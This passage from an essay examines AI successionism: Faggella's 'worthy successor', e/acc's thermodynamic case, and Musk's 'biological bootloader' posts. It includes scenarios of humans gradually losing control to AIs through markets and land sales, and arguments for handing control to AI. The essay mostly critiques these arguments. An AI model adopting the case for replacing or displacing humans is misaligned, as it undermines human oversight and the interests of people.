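Human survival matters in this calculation only as a way of keeping the flame alight until the successor is ready. This is the main difference between Faggella and his allies. Carson wants to slow down to protect people who would otherwise get hurt. Faggella may care about them too, but his argument for waiting doesn't depend on that concern.

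While nobody knows how to build a worthy successor, the two sides can support many of the same laws, but they would disagree about what to do once somebody seemed to have built one. If the best scientists agreed in 2090 that an AI was conscious, wiser than any human and still improving, Carson could still say that people should stay in charge, but Faggella would have to say that it was time to hand over control.

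Faggella explained his map of the futures people prefer in an interview with Koetsier, *After AGI with Dan Faggella*. He described the "preservation camp" as people who think nobody should ever create anything that goes beyond humanity, whether strong AI or a computer connected to the brain. He offered the map to help people talk without dividing into us and them. It is useful because two people who want the same law this year may want very different futures in the end.

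Faggella's wish to wait answers the charge of being pro-extinction if the charge is that he wants humans gone soon or doesn't care what replaces them. Waiting would also matter a great deal to people alive today, who might live out their lives undisturbed under his policy and might not under a reckless one. But Faggella doesn't expect even a worthy successor to keep humans around indefinitely, so he still accepts what Torres calls terminal extinction, the end of *Homo sapiens*, as long as it comes late enough and leaves the right successor.

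He could reply that humans will eventually disappear whatever anyone does, and that it is better to leave a good successor than none. This argument is sensible for the very distant future, but much less persuasive if the successor arrives in a century or two, when humans could otherwise have carried on for a very long time. He also hasn't settled who would declare an AI worthy, or what would happen to people who disagreed.

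### Valuable to whom?

Samuel's main objection is to ranking species from the point of view of the cosmos. She argues that value is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us". If she is right, the universe has no preferences, so it can't prefer AI to people.

She doesn't want to freeze humanity as it is, so Faggella's joke about chromosomes doesn't apply to her. She agrees with the successionists that humans won't look the same in a million years, and she thinks it is inadequate to say, as Pope Leo did in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, that our duty is "to remain profoundly human". She points out that *Homo sapiens* has always changed, and that farming even reshaped our jaws. She wants people to choose changes according to what is good for them, which gives them no reason to make way for something else.

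Faggella's best reply starts from Samuel's own premise that value is always value to someone. If that is true, conscious AIs would be someone too, and their lives would be valuable to them. A trillion of them might have wonderful lives. Samuel can hardly say that these lives wouldn't count just because they weren't human.

But this argument is much more persuasive about AIs that already exist than about AIs that nobody has built. Once conscious AIs exist, people may owe them a great deal. It doesn't follow that people must create them, least of all if they expect humanity to die out as a result. A couple who are sure their child would have a wonderful life still do nothing wrong if they decide not to have one.

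*Alignment and succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers successionists another reply. If there is no cosmic standard and everyone should simply pursue what they want, then AI researchers will get powerful AI, and the AI will get what it wants, which may be the universe. Succession then happens without anyone having to claim that it is morally best. The post adds that a rule against aggression might not prevent this, since humans could gradually lose control without anyone violating their property rights. People might sell their land to AI companies at a good price, one farm at a time, until they no longer owned enough to live on.

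This is a fair warning to anyone who thinks respect for property will be enough to protect humanity, but it works less well as a defence of succession. If everyone may pursue their own desires, so may the billions who would like their grandchildren to inherit the Earth, for instance by voting for a law that stops the researchers.

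## Guillaume Verdon, e/acc and Elon Musk: growth, evolution and counter-attack

Faggella would make an AI prove itself worthy before it took over, whereas Guillaume Verdon would let AIs compete and wants to speed up the competition. Verdon is a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google before co-founding Extropic, a start-up that designs AI chips. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, he introduced e/acc on Twitter in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. Forbes identified him in December 2023, partly by matching his voice in old talks to Beff's on Twitter.

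Critics say Verdon would be content for machines to replace humanity. The charge goes back to a post he wrote with his e/acc co-founder, who uses the pseudonym bayeslord. Verdon's fullest answers are in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*.

### The argument from thermodynamics

Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, start from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. Their argument has five main steps:

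1. Matter with a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of that energy and gives it off as heat. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. Living things do this well, and they do more of it as they multiply, so physics favours life that grows.
3. Intelligence helps living things find energy and other resources, so physics favours intelligence too.
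4. Companies and states compete for resources in much the same way. Capitalism directs resources to whatever helps civilization grow, which makes it a form of intelligence.
5. People should therefore speed the process up and follow the "will of the universe".

The first step relies on real physics. England built on a formula by Gavin Crooks, which compares the chance of a process running forwards with the chance of it running backwards:

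P(backwards) / P(forwards) = e^(−S)

Here S is the entropy the process produces, which measures how thoroughly it spreads energy out. When a 170-gram billiard ball rolling at 2 metres a second slows to a stop, friction turns about a third of a joule into heat, which makes S about 80 billion billion. The atoms in the table could all push together and send the ball back, but the chance is one in a number with about 36 billion billion digits.

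England extended this to compare two possible outcomes. According to *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay that works through his paper, four things make an outcome more likely:

- It is close to thermal equilibrium.
- The steps that lead to it are simple enough to reverse.
- Getting there dissipates a lot of energy on average.
- The amount of energy dissipated varies little from one route to another.

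Jezos and bayeslord need the third to outweigh the others, and often it doesn't. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives roughly as much sunlight in total, and it turns that sunlight into heat without any life. Sunlight that falls on bare soil becomes heat just as surely as sunlight that a tree uses first. The essay accepts England's derivation but concludes that it can't be used to predict whether a given planet will develop life, let alone what will happen to the whole universe, which has no known outside supply of energy.

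Even if the physics did favour growth, the fifth step wouldn't follow. A commenter on the founding post imagined a doctor who won't treat your mother's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil. High infant mortality was also natural, as the essay on England points out, and people were right to resist it.

Verdon told Fridman that thermodynamics is like gravity, which people have to obey whether or not they believe in it. But gravity doesn't need a movement to support it, and people who understand it can build parachutes to slow a fall. He also described his claim more modestly, as "a statistical statement about the future", and said that optimism makes a good future more likely. This explains how a movement could make a difference, but it also means that people have a choice, and physics doesn't determine what they should choose.

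He has a better argument, which starts from something people already value. Because we cherish life and consciousness, he said, we have a responsibility to spread them, since "the options are to grow or die". "Grow or die" is an exaggeration, as horseshoe crabs have lasted for hundreds of millions of years without leaving Earth. He is right that nothing can stay here forever, but we have a very long time to decide who or what should leave.

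Verdon's measure of progress has a similar problem. He wants to judge civilization by the energy it uses. A country could raise its score by wasting energy, although he said the measure "cannot be gamed". One of e/acc's goals is to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by energy use. The first milestone is to use as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, roughly 9,000 times what people use now. A planet of unconscious machines could reach it and would score as well as a planet of happy people that used the same amount of energy.

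### Does it matter who carries the intelligence?

The most quoted line in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* is that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". A substrate is whatever a mind runs on, such as a brain or a computer chip. The founders contrast this with transhumanism, which they think is too attached to the human form. Beff calls himself a post-humanist and believes consciousness and intelligence must move to non-biological substrates to reach the stars.

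The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because many transhumanists would upload their minds to computers. "Non-biological" could mean a human mind running on a chip or a separate AI. *Homo sapiens* might disappear either way, but people would survive only in the first case. The post allows both readings, so critics can reasonably ask Verdon which he means.

The founders also predict that people will one day look back on human-centred views of intelligence as we now look back on the belief that everything revolves around the Earth. Verdon repeated the comparison when speaking to Fridman. He said that human intelligence is one point in a very large space of possible intelligences, and that it is humbling to learn we aren't at the centre of it.

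That is probably true, but it doesn't determine what anyone should care about. The discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun gave nobody a reason to care less about the people living on it. Verdon's own example of a benefit of astronomy was satellites that warn us of solar flares, and he valued them because they protect our wellbeing, which is a good human-centred reason.

The further charge from some critics, that Verdon doesn't care about consciousness, is unfair to what he has said. He told Fridman that part of e/acc is to appreciate "the preciousness of consciousness in our universe", and the founding post is full of plans to spread it. But he and bayeslord wrote that there is "no need to worry" about "zombie" intelligences, meaning clever machines that feel nothing, because conscious ones would outcompete them.

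They give little evidence for this prediction. Evolution did produce conscious animals, which suggests that consciousness was useful to them or came along with something that was. But chess programs beat every human player, and hardly anyone thinks the programs are conscious. If Verdon is wrong, the competition he wants to speed up could end with no consciousness at all, which would be a catastrophe by his own standards. Faggella would wait until we know whether consciousness would survive.

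### Wolves, dogs and markets

Fridman asked Verdon whether he was concerned that AI would replace humans. Verdon answered that humans will most likely augment themselves with AI, and that these people and purely artificial minds "will coexist". He added that "we may dilute ourselves", since many workers might be AIs, but he didn't say that replacement would be good.

Fridman then raised Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans and could lead to human extinction. Verdon replied that the market does the selecting, and favours AIs that are useful to people. He compared this to breeding wolves into dogs. He also thought humans with AI would be a powerful combination, and said "it's not clear to me that pure AI would select out that combination".

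This is a fairly cautious denial. The comparison with dogs works while people do the breeding, or in this case the buying. If AIs come to run companies that mostly sell to other AIs, the market will favour whatever is useful to AIs.

Verdon also told Fridman that we will converge on whatever arrangement of matter or information grows the most. If so, even a small advantage in growth matters. Suppose firms run by people and AI together grow by 10% a year, and firms run by AI alone grow by 12%. If the AI-only firms start with 1% of the economy, they will have half of it after about 255 years. The mixed firms will also have grown enormously, so they can fall behind without dying out. But if everyone needs the same land and electricity, the AI-only firms could eventually outbid people for both.

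Verdon doesn't explain what would protect humans at that point. He offered a choice between joining the acceleration and going back to the forest. This leaves out Carson's option, in which AI stays a tool, and the option of going a little more slowly.

### The charge against the critics

Verdon is more forceful when he criticizes his opponents. He told Fridman that one of the biggest existential risks is a few companies and a government jointly controlling AI. He called safety "the perfect cover for centralization of power", though he added that he wasn't saying it was corrupt now. He also argued that big AI companies help write heavy regulations because smaller rivals can't afford to comply.

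Sutton made the same complaint about central control, but Verdon says more about who benefits. The worry is reasonable, because large companies often find it easier to meet expensive rules, and a government with the only powerful AI could oppress people very effectively. Someone who fears AI should be able to agree with all of this and still ask for rules that don't hand control to a few firms.

It doesn't answer the charge about extinction, though, and Verdon judges the dangers of AI and tyranny by different standards. He refused to give a probability that AI would kill most people, saying the world is too chaotic to predict. A few minutes later he said that centralized tyranny had "a much higher likelihood" than the scenarios that worry his critics. He can fairly cite history as evidence for the danger of tyranny, since nobody has yet lived under a superintelligence. But if the world is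 too chaotic to predict, he can't say which danger is more likely either.

Instead of regulation, he proposes making whoever deploys an AI liable for what it does, so that companies will want to buy reliable AIs. This could work well for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but it works badly for extinction, because a company worth $1 billion can't lose more than $1 billion in court. If its product had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, liability would give the company only about $1 million of incentive to prevent that, even if someone were left to sue.

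### Beff and Guillaume

Verdon sounds different under his own name than he does as Beff. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* quotes Beff telling AI developers that they were building an artificial god while e/acc was building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". Verdon told Fridman that calling thermodynamics a god was part of the fun. He said Beff began as a character who made Verdon's own thoughts "a bit more extreme", but that the two identities had since begun to merge.

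He also said that the movement had grown by hiding "deep truths" in jokes, so that outsiders couldn't tell how serious it was. A critic may therefore take one of Beff's jokes literally, or miss what Verdon believes by ignoring Beff. The founding post is a more reliable guide to his views, because it contains hardly any jokes and he defended its main ideas to Fridman under his own name.

Interviewers have tended to stress the parts of Verdon's views that their audiences would like. Reason, a libertarian magazine, introduced him as someone who wants to keep advanced AI out of the control of any single company or government. The investor Joe Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, presented e/acc as a cure for gloom about technology and discussed how it fits with religion. In Bankless' *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (2024), Verdon warns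 that AI doomers are taking humanity in the worst possible direction. The physicist Steve Hsu covered similar ground in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an undated interview for a documentary that includes chapters titled "Accelerate or Die" and "Doomers Power Centralization".

Verdon's followers don't all share his post-humanism, and some may just want cheaper nuclear power. The founding post attributes post-humanism only to "parts of e/acc". Another early post, which Fridman read aloud, has much more ordinary goals: more energy, larger populations, economic growth and space travel "so that humanity can spread beyond the earth". Verdon described e/acc as a thin framework and encouraged people to start their own versions. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, did so with d/acc, which Verdon saw as a middle way between e/acc and AI safety.

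### Elon Musk and the bootloader

Elon Musk used to be on the other side of this argument. On 3 August 2014, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he posted that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". In the full post, which Quotewise reproduces, he added that it was "increasingly probable" that they were. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and then hands over control.

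The following year Musk argued about AI with Larry Page, the Google co-founder. Page called him a speciesist for putting humans ahead of the digital minds that might come after them, and Musk accepted the label. Successionists still answer their critics with the same charge.

Verdon told Fridman in 2023 that Musk's support for AI regulation was hard to reconcile with his dislike of regulation elsewhere. He advised people to "look at the actions, not just the words," and thought Musk was hedging, since Musk's company Neuralink was developing brain implants that might let people merge with AI.

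Musk's language had also changed by October 2026, when he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces the post, which had 5.6 million views, and some of the replies. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called it terrifying and wrote that the world's richest man was "ready to replace humans with machines". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had revealed his true views. Dean Ball of OpenAI, a competitor of Musk's, took him to mean that humanity was building its successor species.

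In *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans*, Novak (2026) concluded that Musk "has no allegiance to humanity as a species". He noted that Musk often talks about extending "the light of consciousness" beyond Earth and that this phrase doesn't mention humans.

The post can also be read more mildly. Musk was replying to a supporter who had remarked that Musk was already "calling it SI in 2014". SI is short for superintelligence, a term President Trump likes to use for AI. The conversation was about vocabulary, so Musk may have been playing on his old joke. He may also have been consoling himself. Someone who fears that humans are only a bootloader could say that reaching the stars would at least be a good result for one, and still hope that we turn out to be more than that.

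Sending superintelligence to the stars also does not require anyone on Earth to die. A computer keeps its bootloader after starting up because the next startup will require it. Taken literally, the bootloader metaphor fits a handover of control better than extinction, although humans kept in case of a restart would have little control over their own future.

Musk's other reported views that year are hard to reconcile with wanting people gone. *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire* (Rogelberg, 2026) described him in January presenting his companies as a way to save humanity, which may be the only intelligent life in the universe. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that he still had concerns about AI safety when he wrote the October post.

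But a few days after that post, in a discussion about how people treat AI models, Musk wrote that it is wrong to be cruel to something that "believes it is experiencing pain". In November he wrote that consciousness is "either an illusion or ubiquitous on a gradient", as The News International's *What if silicon is conscious?* (2026) reported. If humans matter because they are the only conscious beings we know of, that reason for valuing them is weaker once machines are conscious too. Musk didn't draw that conclusion, and someone can be kind to machines without wanting to be replaced by them. To decide between the readings, we would need to know whether he would call it a success if superintelligence reached the stars and no humans were left.
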